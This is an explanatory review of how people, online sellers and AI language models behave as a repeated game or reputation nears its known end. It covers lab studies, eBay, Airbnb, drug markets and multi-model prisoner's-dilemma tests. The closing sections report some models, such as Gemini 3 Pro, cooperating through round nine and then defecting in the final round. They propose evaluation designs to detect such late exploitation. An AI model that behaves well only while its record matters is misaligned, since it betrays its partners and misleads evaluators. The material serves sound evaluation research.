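The theory's predictions about how payoffs affect play are hard to believe. In the trust game, a partner at the threshold trusts A with probability (a − 1)/a, where a is the gain from cheating. This probability is one-half when a is 2, as given earlier, and two-thirds when a is 3, so the theory predicts that partners become more trusting as the temptation to cheat grows. A model can describe average play well at one set of payoffs and still predict poorly what happens when an evaluator changes them.

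### People who cooperate with no reputation to build

In Andreoni and Miller's Strangers condition, cooperation persisted through 200 single rounds, even though it could not earn a player any later reward. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic, and that the reputations in the other conditions were therefore "well-deserved".

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, tried to separate altruism from reputation building. They had 40 people play 20 single rounds, matched so that no choice could affect the behavior of any later partner. Another 30 people played ten single rounds and then two ten-round runs. In the last ten of the 20 single rounds, 22% of choices were cooperative, compared with 52% in the first ten-round run and 57% in the second. Five of the 40 people (12.5%) cooperated in more than half of those ten single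 rounds, and Cooper and colleagues classed them as altruists.

Such a small share of altruists cannot produce a cooperation rate above 50%, but the reputation model did not fit the data either. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, nearly 70% of players cooperate in round one and fewer than 10% by round five, because a record of unbroken cooperation becomes convincing only if many exploiters defect early. In the experiment, cooperation stayed above 50% through round nine, and players still cooperated in 14 of the 60 choices in round ten. Only 3 of the 30 pairings were consistent with the model.

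That last figure makes the theory look worse than it is. Cooper and colleagues counted a pairing as inconsistent with the model if either player cooperated in the last round or after a defection, because they took the model to mean that everyone is selfish and only suspects that others are not. If some people are committed cooperators and others imitate them, the committed ones will cooperate in round ten, and their pairings will fail the test even though reputation affects how people play. The slow decline in cooperation through the middle rounds is a more serious problem for the theory, although it counts against only one equilibrium with one assumed type of altruist, and other types would produce different patterns of cooperation.

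Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, modelled a mixed population of this kind. Some people in their model always prefer to cooperate, some never do, and others prefer to cooperate only if their partner is likely enough to cooperate too, with a threshold that varies from person to person. The game has two rounds, so cooperating in the first can persuade a partner to cooperate in the second.

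The experimenters kept the total stakes fixed and varied how they were split between two rounds. As the share in round two grows, the model predicts more cooperation in round one, because players give up less to make a good impression and can gain more from it later. Beyond a certain point, though, mutual cooperation in round one is increasingly likely to be followed by defection. Players earn most when the stakes in round two are one and a half to two times those in round one, and the experiment confirmed that starting with smaller stakes is best. Low early stakes thus help people cooperate, but they also make early cooperation weaker evidence of what a partner will do when more is at stake.

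### How the first defection moves with experience

People had to learn to cooperate before they discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) report an experiment in which 35 students played 25 runs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their choices by intercom and wrote down a reason for each one. In the first run, only 2 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then defected until the end once either player had defected. In run 13, 16 pairs did so, and in the last five runs 96% did. Selten and Stoecker objected that if cooperation came from flawless reasoning about reputation, it should have appeared in the first run.

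The average round in which players meant to defect first then moved earlier, from 9.2 in run 13 to 7.4 in run 25. The students played in separate groups of about six, and the groups' averages diverged. By run 25 the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would vanish or settle at some level.

They explained the drift with a simple learning rule:

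1. A player whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next run.
2. A player who defected in the same round as the partner may do likewise, but is less likely to.
3. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, because the partner might have gone on cooperating.

Players moved in a direction that the rule excludes in only 21 of 585 cases. They can follow this rule without reasoning back from round ten or forming a belief about types. The measurements are partly guesswork, however. In 198 of 621 cases, the partner defected first, so the player's own plan never came into effect. For 114 of those, Selten and Stoecker had to estimate the plan from the player's stated expectations and earlier behavior.

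Andreoni and Miller's data seemed to show the opposite trend. In their Partners condition, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 in the first run to 5.5 in the twentieth. Both experiments used ten-round runs, so run length cannot explain the difference, and the payoffs were almost the same once rescaled.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and found why the first defection comes later, on average, as players gain experience. Beginners often defect early, go back to cooperating and then defect again. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until the partner defects or a chosen round arrives, and defect from then on. The chosen round moves earlier with practice, but the disappearance of erratic early defections has a larger effect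 on the average. In the earlier experiments with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players' sequences of choices fitted a threshold strategy in the first run. By the last run, more than three-quarters did in all but one case.

Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with New York University undergraduates, who played 20 or 30 runs of either four or eight rounds. Each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

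To compare the versions, they asked how many partners would have to be conditional cooperators before cooperating paid as well as always defecting. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, with both divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Over H rounds with a partner that cooperates until the first defection, cooperating throughout earns H and defecting at once earns 1 + g. With a partner that always defects, a player who starts by cooperating loses l, and one who defects from the start gets 0. The two plans pay equally when the share of cooperative partners is

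l ÷ (H − 1 + l − g).

For the ten-round example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share is about 6%. In the table, the first figure in each pair covers runs 1 to 15 and the second covers runs 16 to 30.

| Version | Cooperative partners needed | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, 20% | 4%, 3% | 1.5, 1.3 |
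| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, 57% | 8%, 4% | 2.8, 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, 45% | 10%, 4% | 1.9, 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, 88% | 9%, 3% | 5.3, 5.3 |

In the two middle rows, early cooperation requires the same share of cooperative partners to be profitable. The rates of cooperation in round one did not differ significantly between them, although backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer run. A longer run therefore seems to raise early cooperation mainly by making it more profitable, and much less because people lose track of the reasoning.

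In the easy eight-round version, the average round of first defection did not change with experience, but defection came earlier among pairs that cooperated in round one. Excluding round one, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier for every ten runs. Overall cooperation rose from 48% in the first run to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth, so an experimenter who stopped after eight runs would have reported that experience makes people more cooperative.

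Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 runs. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation in the early rounds was still common when the simulations ended, though it was still declining. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had similarly found that in simulated evolution, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation.

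### A month of daily play

An afternoon in a laboratory is too short to show whether the decline in cooperation ever stops. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had the same people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 ten-round games, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

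During the first week, first defections gradually moved to earlier rounds, as in the earlier experiments. From day seven, their distribution no longer changed detectably from one day to the next. By then, most players defected in the last few rounds. But 36 of the 94 cooperated through all ten rounds unless their partner defected first, and did so in at least 80% of their runs. They earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first. This is how a committed cooperator would behave, and 33 of the 36 described their strategy that way in an exit survey.

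Mao and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the minority of steady cooperators was sustaining everyone else's cooperation. The other simulated players learned from experience which threshold strategy earned the most. Without steady cooperators, defection spread back to round one within 400 runs. When steady cooperators made up 40% of the population, the others settled on a first defection at about round eight and stayed there for at least 4,000 runs. Steady cooperators had to exceed roughly 10% of the population to have this effect. The mechanism is close to that of Kreps and colleagues, except that in the simulation the other players learn how common steady cooperators are by meeting them.

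Embrey and colleagues give less weight to committed players. When they removed the most cooperative subjects from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. The month-long experiment favored cooperation more, since cooperating was worthwhile there if just 11% of partners were conditional cooperators, compared with 19% in the easiest version of the other experiment. Players could also work out that they would meet the same people again, and some said that the length of the experiment made cooperation the rational choice. Because a last round could be followed by hundreds more with the same people, some of the 36 might have defected in a setting that really was about to end.

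The first day's data alone would have overstated the number of committed cooperators. At first, more than 40% of players seemed to cooperate to the end as long as their partner did, but some of them stopped only after partners had repeatedly defected against them in the final rounds. One wrote that they began by defecting in round ten, then moved to round nine and finally to round eight. Cooperation was also higher in the first run of a new day than in the last run of the day before, by about 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten, so a night away undid part of what players had learned.

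### Reputation, altruism or slow learning

Each explanation accounts for something the others don't. Reputation building explains why people cooperate far more in runs than in single rounds, and altruism explains why a minority cooperates even when they can gain nothing by it. The pattern also takes a dozen runs to form and then keeps shifting, which neither of these explains but which one would expect if people adjust to their last few partners.

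Embrey and colleagues review other experiments that suggest people learn how to play from experience more than they reason through the whole game. Kagel and McGee (2016) had two people share each role and recorded their discussions. These teams defected earlier than individuals did. They tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might have the same idea. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) added random noise to the payoffs without changing their averages. Players were then slower to learn both to cooperate early and to defect late, though backward induction applies equally well with or without the noise.

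Cox and colleagues (2015) tested reputation building more directly, in a version of the game where one player moves first. They showed the first mover how the partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation went up, although it should have gone down if it depends on doubt about the partner's type, since the information removed some of that doubt. They proposed that players use a naive guess about the partner to pick a round in advance, reciprocate until that round, and then defect for good.

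People partly learn the end zone through experience, so a single run with an announced end records how beginners play. Beginners defect erratically at the start and cooperate too long at the end, while people who have played the same length many times do neither. If agents can learn between runs and will face many interactions of the same known length, testing only their first encounter will probably overestimate how late a late exploiter defects and how many agents are committed cooperators. Averaging over all the runs can hide the change, because steadier cooperation in the early rounds can offset earlier defection in the late ones. The evaluator needs to compare the first runs with the last, round by round, and separate the pairs that began by cooperating from those that never did.

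## What sellers in online markets do before they leave

Sellers in online markets build up records over years, earn money from them and mostly choose when to stop, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter ends the run and reputations last no longer than the session. Researchers can use ratings to check whether buyers fared worse as a seller's exit approached, but the reason is harder to determine. One seller may have planned to take advantage of a good record once it was no longer needed, as a late exploiter would. Another may have run into trouble first, collected complaints and then stopped trying because the record was no longer worth protecting. Both leave a cluster of bad ratings at the end, so researchers have to tell them apart by what happened earlier and why they left.

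### A first bad rating on eBay

In the early 2000s, the buyer and seller in an eBay auction could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and anyone could read the ratings. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) used them to reconstruct sellers' careers. It found that a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. After four weeks of this decline, a seller would be making about 40% fewer sales than if the earlier growth had continued. Later negative ratings did much less harm.

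Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2006 working paper, whose growth rates differ slightly, describes the data in detail. The 819 sellers sold laptops, collectible coins and Beanie Babies (soft toys). The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. Only about 41% of sales received a rating, so the number of ratings is a proxy for the number of sales.

The rating itself seems to have caused the fall in sales. A seller who is losing interest may give worse service and also list fewer goods, which could explain the fall without the rating. But Cabral and Hortaçsu also looked at 41 sellers whose first negative was a mistake, because the buyer had chosen "negative" and then written praise. These sellers' growth fell too, from about 14% a week to −12%.

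A seller whose record is no longer perfect has less to lose from another negative rating, and the second negative rating came sooner than the first. Among 311 sellers with several negative ratings, the first came after 241 rated sales on average and the second after another 189. For laptops, the most expensive goods in the sample, the figures were 93 and 59. In the published version of the study, later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first.

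Did sellers get worse, or did buyers become readier to complain? Cabral and Hortaçsu tested several ways in which buyers might have changed:

- Sellers often retaliated with a negative of their own, which could frighten buyers into silence. But they were no likelier to retaliate against a first negative than against later ones.
- The buyers who gave first negatives were no more critical of other sellers than the buyers who gave second negatives.
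- A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second to be nastier 51% of the time, which is no different from chance.
- Buyers gave much the same reasons for first and second negatives.

Later evidence from eBay casts some doubt on Cabral and Hortaçsu's conclusion that sellers had changed their behavior. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) studied negative ratings that buyers had given by mistake and eBay later removed. While such a rating was visible, other buyers became more likely to leave a rating, and those ratings were more likely to be negative. A temporary error gives a seller little reason to stop trying, so Hui and colleagues attribute the change to buyers, who learn more from a bad experience when they are less sure of the seller. Some of the 25% may therefore be a change in reporting. Sellers going through a bad patch,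 with an unreliable supplier for example, would also collect negatives close together without having chosen to treat buyers worse.

Cabral and Hortaçsu's own explanation extends the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues to sellers who cannot fully control how a sale turns out. A good seller satisfies nearly every buyer, while a bad seller satisfies most buyers if it makes an effort and fewer if it does not. A bad seller makes the effort while its record is perfect, to pass for a good one. Suppose buyers think 80% of sellers are good, a good seller disappoints one buyer in 1,000, and a bad seller making an effort disappoints one in 50. One complaint against a new seller then cuts the probability that it is good from 80% to 17%. A bad seller stops making the effort at that point because it has lost most of the reputation it was working for.

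This happens only if the seller cares moderately about future sales. A seller who cares little about them never tries, and one who cares about them almost as much as about present sales may behave in many different ways.

In this model, an accident sets off the bad conduct, not the end of the seller's career. A good record can thus lose its value because it is damaged, as well as because the seller has little time left to use it. Evaluators can test for this in the middle of a run by giving an agent an undeserved bad rating and comparing its later conduct with that of an identical agent whose record they left alone. If only the first agent begins to cheat, its good record had kept it from cheating before.

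### The last 25 sales

Cabral and Hortaçsu checked their 819 sellers again in January 2004. By then, 152 had made no transactions for 45 days and another 104 had account names that eBay no longer recognised. For the sellers who had left and whose records were still available, they compared each seller's last 25 sales with the seller's whole history. On average, 4.38% of the last 25 ratings were negative or neutral, compared with 1.61% over the whole history.

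The difference is statistically clear, but it amounts to about seven extra bad ratings for every ten departing sellers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negatives in her last 25 sales, a rate of 44% compared with a career average of 0.6%. The average across departing sellers would be about the same if one in 15 ended like this and the rest did not change, or if every seller became slightly careless.

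The seller with 22,755 positive ratings is the best candidate for planned exploitation in the eBay data, because her record was nearly spotless until the complaints began. But illness or a failing business could also have led to the complaints, and ratings alone cannot rule that out.

Most of the other evidence on exit points towards sellers who were already doing badly. The predicted chance of leaving fell from 60% to about 20% as the number of positive ratings rose from about 3 to about 55. Cabral and Hortaçsu also tried to predict "opportunistic" exits, defined as those where the share of negatives in the seller's last 25 sales was more than twice the seller's lifetime share. The number of negatives a seller had in May 2003, months before the check on who had left, predicted these exits better than the number of positives. We would expect this pattern from sellers in decline, but not from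 sellers who kept a good record while planning to exploit it.

The definition of an opportunistic exit is loose, though. One bad rating in 25 is 4%, more than twice the average lifetime rate of 1.61%, so a single bad rating is enough for an average seller to meet it. A seller whose rate stayed at 1.61% would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one bad rating in any 25 sales. Many of the exits that Cabral and Hortaçsu labelled opportunistic may therefore have been ordinary.

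### Hosts who knew they had to leave

Sellers on eBay chose when to quit, so poor service may have led to their exit, rather than the coming exit leading to poor service. To tell which came first, researchers need sellers who know in advance that they must leave, for a reason unrelated to their service. *Rating Systems and the End-Game Effect* (Belletti, Pronkina and Rossi, 2024) studies such sellers on Airbnb, where hosts rent out homes for short stays. Los Angeles introduced a Home-Sharing Ordinance with new eligibility rules, which forced hosts who did not meet them off the platform. These hosts could anticipate their exit, much like players in a run with an announced end.

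Airbnb guests rate several aspects of a stay separately. Belletti and colleagues used the ratings for check-in, communication and cleanliness as measures of effort, because a host can improve all of these by working harder. They compared these ratings with the rating for location, which a host can't change. All the ratings should fall together if guests became harder to please, but the effort ratings should fall relative to location if hosts stopped trying. For example, if cleanliness dropped by 0.10 points and location by 0.02, this method would attribute 0.08 points of the drop in cleanliness to the host.

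After the city announced the rule and while it was putting it into effect, the departing hosts' ratings for effort fell significantly relative to their ratings for location. Effort fell in the last part of the hosts' time on the platform. According to a later summary by Belletti, it fell more for listings with a stronger reputation or a longer review history.

Of all the market evidence, this comes closest to showing that sellers let standards slip because their reputation is about to become worthless. The hosts had not failed, and those with the best records let standards slip the most. We would expect the opposite if sellers were giving up after a run of complaints. The result also fits the theory, since only hosts who have been working to protect their reputation can stop doing so.

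Other factors could also explain the size of the difference between hosts. A listing with nearly perfect ratings has more room to fall than one with mediocre ratings. A long history also protects a host who intends to stay. A three-star review pulls an average of 4.8 down to about 4.71 if the host has 20 earlier reviews, but only to 4.79 if there are 200. The comparison with location doesn't rule out practical problems of closing down, such as a cleaner who has already found other work.

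The misconduct was also mild. A host who cleans less carefully saves effort at a guest's expense, which is much less serious than taking the money and providing no room. The study therefore shows that people respond to a known end, but it provides little evidence of how many would commit outright fraud.

Departing hosts let their standards slip less when they competed with highly rated listings nearby. Belletti and colleagues explain that a poor rating hurts a host more when guests have good alternatives close by. Even a host with a fixed departure date still wants bookings until then. The same would apply to agents in a test, whose late conduct may depend on whether their partners can switch to other agents in the remaining rounds.

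### Vendors whom nobody can sue

An eBay seller or Airbnb host who commits fraud can be sued or reported to the police. On anonymous drug markets, buyers cannot go to court, and they often have to give vendors a postal address, which a vendor can leak in retaliation for a complaint. These markets therefore rely more on ratings to deter fraud, although they also use escrow, holding a payment until the goods arrive.

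*Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) studied eight anonymous online markets that operated between 2011 and 2023, from Silk Road to Nemesis. The data cover about 16,000 vendor accounts, 4 million ratings and an estimated $520 million in sales. So much trade would hardly be possible if vendors usually cheated, yet buyers commonly complain on forums about adulterated drugs and orders that never came.

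Cuevas and Christin first examined which vendors last. They used a survival model to estimate how a vendor's characteristics relate to its hazard, the chance that an active vendor disappears in a given week. They compared vendors within the same revenue quartile of each market and controlled for the type of goods. In seven of the eight markets, vendors whose average rating was one point higher on a five-point scale had a significantly lower hazard. The reduction ranged from 33% on Alphabay to 64% on Nemesis. On Hansa, vendors praised on outside forums also had a lower hazard, while criticism on those forums had no clear effect.

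In the second part, Cuevas and Christin tested whether an observer could tell who was about to leave. Each week, a model predicted whether each active vendor would disappear within a month, disappear between one and three months later, or stay longer. It did poorly for both groups of leavers, partly because few vendors leave in any given month. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of departures it caught, was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the model only to rank vendors by risk, it worked better than the average rating. They concluded that ratings can explain how long vendors last but fail to predict who will disappear soon.

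The survival model used the average of all the ratings a vendor ever received, including any complaints from its last weeks. A vendor who took payments for two weeks and sent nothing would therefore have a low average because of how it left, even if its ratings had been good until then. Cuevas and Christin also dated a vendor's last sale by its last rating, so complaints about orders that never arrived would make a vendor seem active for some time after it had gone.

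A vendor's average rating over a whole career also changes slowly. One large Nemesis vendor had 742 ratings with an average of 4.99. Cuevas and Christin calculated that an attacker would need about 250 fake one-star reviews to lower that average by one point. A vendor of that size could cheat dozens of customers before buyers could tell much from the score alone.

This pattern supports the conclusion that a high average rating is poor evidence about a vendor's next month. It would also fit if late exploiters and honest vendors behaved alike until shortly before they left, but it doesn't show that they did. Vendors also disappear when they are arrested, move to another market, or retire with every order filled. The study counts all of these as disappearances, and none of them has to show up in the ratings beforehand.

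The average also doesn't reflect the size of the orders. If a vendor fills 99 orders worth $10 each and keeps the payment for a $1,000 order without filling it, it has satisfied 99% of its customers but stolen more than half of the money they paid. A seller can exploit its record this way without leaving the market, by filling cheap orders to keep the record almost intact and defaulting on the few expensive ones. An evaluator should therefore record the stakes of each defection as well as how often an agent defected.

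### What 25 transactions reveal

Hui and colleagues estimated how quickly buyers can learn about sellers from their ratings. For one year, they followed sellers who had listed their first item on eBay in March 2011. In 2022, they also surveyed Americans who regularly shopped online. On average, the respondents thought a new eBay seller had a 70% chance of being high quality. The respondents also estimated how often high-quality and low-quality sellers give buyers a good experience.

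Hui and colleagues put these answers into a model of when buyers leave ratings and fitted the rest of the model to the eBay data. In the model, buyers are more likely to leave a rating when they have learned something new about the seller, and more reluctant to report a bad experience than a good one. This makes sellers look better than they are. According to the survey, high-quality sellers give buyers a good experience about ten percentage points less often than the ratings suggest at face value.

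Even so, buyers learn a seller's type quickly. After 25 transactions, when the seller has about 17 ratings, the chance of identifying its type correctly is above 95%. Buyers would need fewer transactions if they all had to leave ratings, and an evaluator who records every round already has that advantage.

The estimate depends on how Hui and colleagues define a seller's type. In their model, it is the seller's chance of giving a buyer a good experience, and it stays the same from the first sale to the last. Suppose that a high-quality seller pleases nine buyers in ten and a low-quality seller six in ten. Each good experience multiplies the odds that the seller is high-quality by 1.5, and each bad one divides them by 4. After 23 good experiences and 2 bad ones, a buyer who was 70% sure at the start that the seller was high-quality would be more than 99.9% sure.

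If the low-quality seller were instead a late exploiter that behaved just like high-quality sellers until its last month, the buyer's estimate would still be 70% after 25 transactions.

The figure of 25 is therefore useful for measuring how competent and reliable an agent is under ordinary conditions. But it is specific to eBay, because the number of rounds needed depends on how much the better and worse types differ. If better agents succeed 95% of the time and worse ones 93%, an evaluator will need far more than 25 rounds to tell them apart.

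### Ratings that cover only recent conduct

Many rating systems give the most prominence to recent sales, which makes sense because a seller may have improved or declined since its early days. But sellers have less to fear from cheating buyers if they can count on the cheating being forgotten.

Suppose a rating covers a seller's last K deals and buyers pay according to what it shows. A seller with a clean rating makes a profit of 3 on an honest deal and 10 by cheating. While one complaint is visible, buyers pay less and an honest deal earns 2. If two complaints are visible, nobody buys. A seller that cheats whenever its rating is clean earns 10 once and then 2 on each of the next K deals, after which the complaint is no longer visible and the seller can cheat again. Its average profit per deal is (10 + 2K) ÷ (K + 1), compared with 3 for a seller that is always honest.

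| Deals the rating covers | Average profit from cheating whenever the rating is clean | Average profit from constant honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

If the rating covers fewer than seven deals, the seller does best to build up its reputation and then exploit it, in a regular cycle. The seller doesn't have to leave the market to do this, and the cycle can continue for as long as the market exists.

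This cycle makes sellers with a complaint on display safer for buyers than sellers with a clean rating. If 20 of 100 sellers are committed cooperators and the other 80 go through the cycle with a rating that covers five deals, about 33 sellers have a clean rating at any time, and 13 of them are about to cheat. The sellers with a complaint on display are all behaving well, because they are working to get rid of it. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) found that buyers who understand this can rationally keep trading with a seller they know to be an opportunist while it rebuilds its record.

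A seller can also build up its rating by temporarily cutting its prices, as *Harvesting Ratings* shows in a model. Customers tend to give better ratings when they feel they got value for money, so even a low-quality firm can collect good ratings this way and then profit from them. In the model, early customers aren't cheated, but later ones pay too much because the ratings they read reflect the old price.

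Permanent records would stop the cycle, but the eBay study points to a drawback. A seller with a complaint permanently on its record has little reason to behave well afterwards, whereas one whose complaints expire can regain its reputation. Complete records can also weaken the effects of reputation over time. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) cites a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that these effects eventually fade in markets where buyers see only imperfect signs of what a seller did but can look up every past sign. Buyers gradually learn what kind of seller they face, and once everybody knows, the seller gains nothing by pretending to be a different kind.

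Ekmekci proved that a market can avoid this by publishing only a summary of the seller's history. A central body sees the whole history and announces one of a limited number of ratings, so buyers never become sure of the seller's type. If there is some chance that the seller is a committed type, the body can choose the rules so that in some equilibrium the seller always expects to earn nearly as much as if it could bind itself in advance to the best plan. A short memory therefore doesn't have to lead to exploitation, because the outcome depends on how the market turns past conduct into a rating.

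In a multi-agent evaluation, the evaluator can show an agent's partners only the rating they would see in deployment, while keeping the full history. If the agent tends to defect just after an earlier defection has dropped out of its partners' view, that is a sign of planning that an average cooperation rate would hide.

### Starting again under another name

All these incentives work only if a seller's record follows the seller. A seller who can easily open a new account can escape a bad record without waiting for complaints to expire. Cabral and Hortaçsu note that a new identity on eBay was easy to get, so one would expect sellers to abandon their accounts after a first negative rating and return under other names. This also makes their figures on exit harder to interpret, because some of the sellers who seemed to leave may still have been trading.

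Poor treatment of newcomers deters sellers from cheating and returning under a new name. In the trust game from the earlier calculation, an honest deal earns the seller 1 and cheating earns it a. Suppose a new account must complete c deals without profit before buyers trust it. A seller who repeatedly cheats and changes its name earns a once in every c + 1 deals, while an honest seller with an established account earns 1 in each. Honesty earns at least as much only if c is at least a − 1. If cheating earns twice as much as an honest deal, one unprofitable deal is enough to deter it, but if it earns ten times as much, nine are needed. Honest newcomers must also complete these unprofitable deals, since buyers cannot tell them from cheats who have changed their names.

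Buyers on eBay seem to have paid new sellers only a little less than established ones. Cabral and Hortaçsu describe a field experiment by Resnick and colleagues in which an experienced seller sold identical postcards under its own name, which had about 2,000 positive ratings, and under new names with only a few. The established name brought in about 8% more. At that rate, a seller needs 12 or 13 sales to earn as much from the premium as from stealing one payment of the same value. This comparison understates the value of an established name because it leaves out the risk of being caught and the fact that new accounts sell more slowly.

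Sellers can also build a record before they have anything to sell. At the time of the study, eBay's overall score combined the ratings a user received as a buyer and as a seller, and a buyer could earn a positive rating just by paying promptly. The share of sellers who had started out mainly as buyers ranged from 22% for laptops to 38% for Beanie Babies. Collectors often buy before they sell, so this pattern is not necessarily preparation for fraud. Sellers with fewer negative ratings were in fact more likely to have started this way. In the model from Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2004 discussion paper on eBay, this happens because good sellers expect to keep their reputation and so have more to gain from acquiring one.

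Some drug vendors used the same name in several markets instead of hiding behind new ones. In five of the seven markets where Cuevas and Christin could compare them with other vendors, their hazard was 32% to 41% lower. A vendor known by one name in several markets has more to lose by cheating in any of them, although these vendors may just have been more established businesses.

AI agents make the identity problem worse, because a user can replace an agent with an identical copy under a new account in seconds. A test will make agents look more trustworthy than they are if they must keep one name during it but could change names in deployment. It may make them look less trustworthy than they are if it wipes their records after each run, when in deployment they will trade under permanent, verified identities.

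## How AI agents play when they know the last round

A seller's ratings rarely show whether the seller knew it was about to leave. An evaluator testing AI agents can write the number of rounds into the prompt, choose the partners and record every move. Averages from these tests can still be hard to interpret, because an agent that defects late in a run may be responding to the approaching end or to a partner that has just defected.

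### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

In the largest of these tests, Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games are about cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the total number of rounds (ten, all with the same player), the current round number and all earlier moves. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two choices, so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the model.

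Sixteen cheaper models played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed programs, five times per pairing. The nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, played only against the fixed programs, once per program in each game. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 programs, including tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random.

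The table gives the share of runs in which a model cooperated, pooled over the cooperation games and all opponents.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 68 |
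| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 0% | 56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 378 |

A note in the paper lists as few as seven runs for a frontier model, but the percentages fit the larger counts shown here. For example, 56.9% is 41 of 72 runs.

Affonso sorts the models into types by how they play their last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "terminal cooperator" because it cooperated in more than half of its last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro is a "strategic exploiter" because it cooperated in more than half of its ninth rounds but in fewer than 10% of its tenth rounds. GPT-5 Nano is an "unconditional defector" because its cooperation rate stayed below 20% throughout.

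These cut-offs miss some models that play like Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 32 of 68 ninth rounds, just short of the 50% mark, and in only one tenth round. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 17 of 56 ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds. An evaluator looking for late exploiters should therefore compare each model's last round with the round before, however often the model cooperates overall.

The drop in cooperation in round ten barely changes the average over a whole run. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of all rounds, and would have cooperated in 61.6% if it had played round ten as it played round nine.

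### How much of the decline is retaliation

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation seems to fall by almost half between the first round and the last. Most of that drop comes in round two, far from the end. At least three of the 13 programs it played against opened with a defection, and Opus responded to their moves.

Affonso also reports how each model replied to its opponent's previous move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. If a share x of its opponents cooperated in round nine, this habit alone would produce a cooperation rate in round ten of

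0.928x + 0.045(1 − x).

That equals 56.9% when x is about 59%, which is plausible because the opponents cooperated 72% of the time across rounds one to nine. So in most of the runs where Opus defected in round ten, the opponent had most likely just defected against it, and Opus probably did not betray 43% of its partners at the end.

Retaliation cannot explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro. It could have produced a zero only if every opponent had defected in round nine, and one of the opposing programs never defects. Tit-for-tat would also have cooperated in round nine whenever Gemini had cooperated in round eight.

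A sudden drop in cooperation is also informative, because the fixed programs react to earlier moves and ignore the round number, so nothing would make them change suddenly near the end. By the same calculation, about 65% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's opponents would need to have been cooperating just before round nine, but only 29% just before round ten. The programs would not produce such a fall, so much of Sonnet's drop from 60.9% to 32.2% must be a response to the end of the run.

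A slow decline in cooperation is much harder to interpret when live models play one another. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, put three agents in a public goods game, where each can pay into a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. The agents knew there would be ten rounds. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell until most of them were keeping their money. Because cooperation was already falling in the early rounds, and each defection gave the others a reason to stop paying, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of knowing the last round. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also now old.

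### Tests that would separate the two causes

An evaluator can separate retaliation from defection at the end by changing one feature of the test at a time.

| Change to a ten-round test | Agent that only retaliates | Agent that defects because nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| The partner cooperates in every round | Cooperates in round ten | Defects in round ten |
| The partner defects once, in round five | Defects soon afterwards, then may cooperate again | Defects in round ten, whatever it did in round six |
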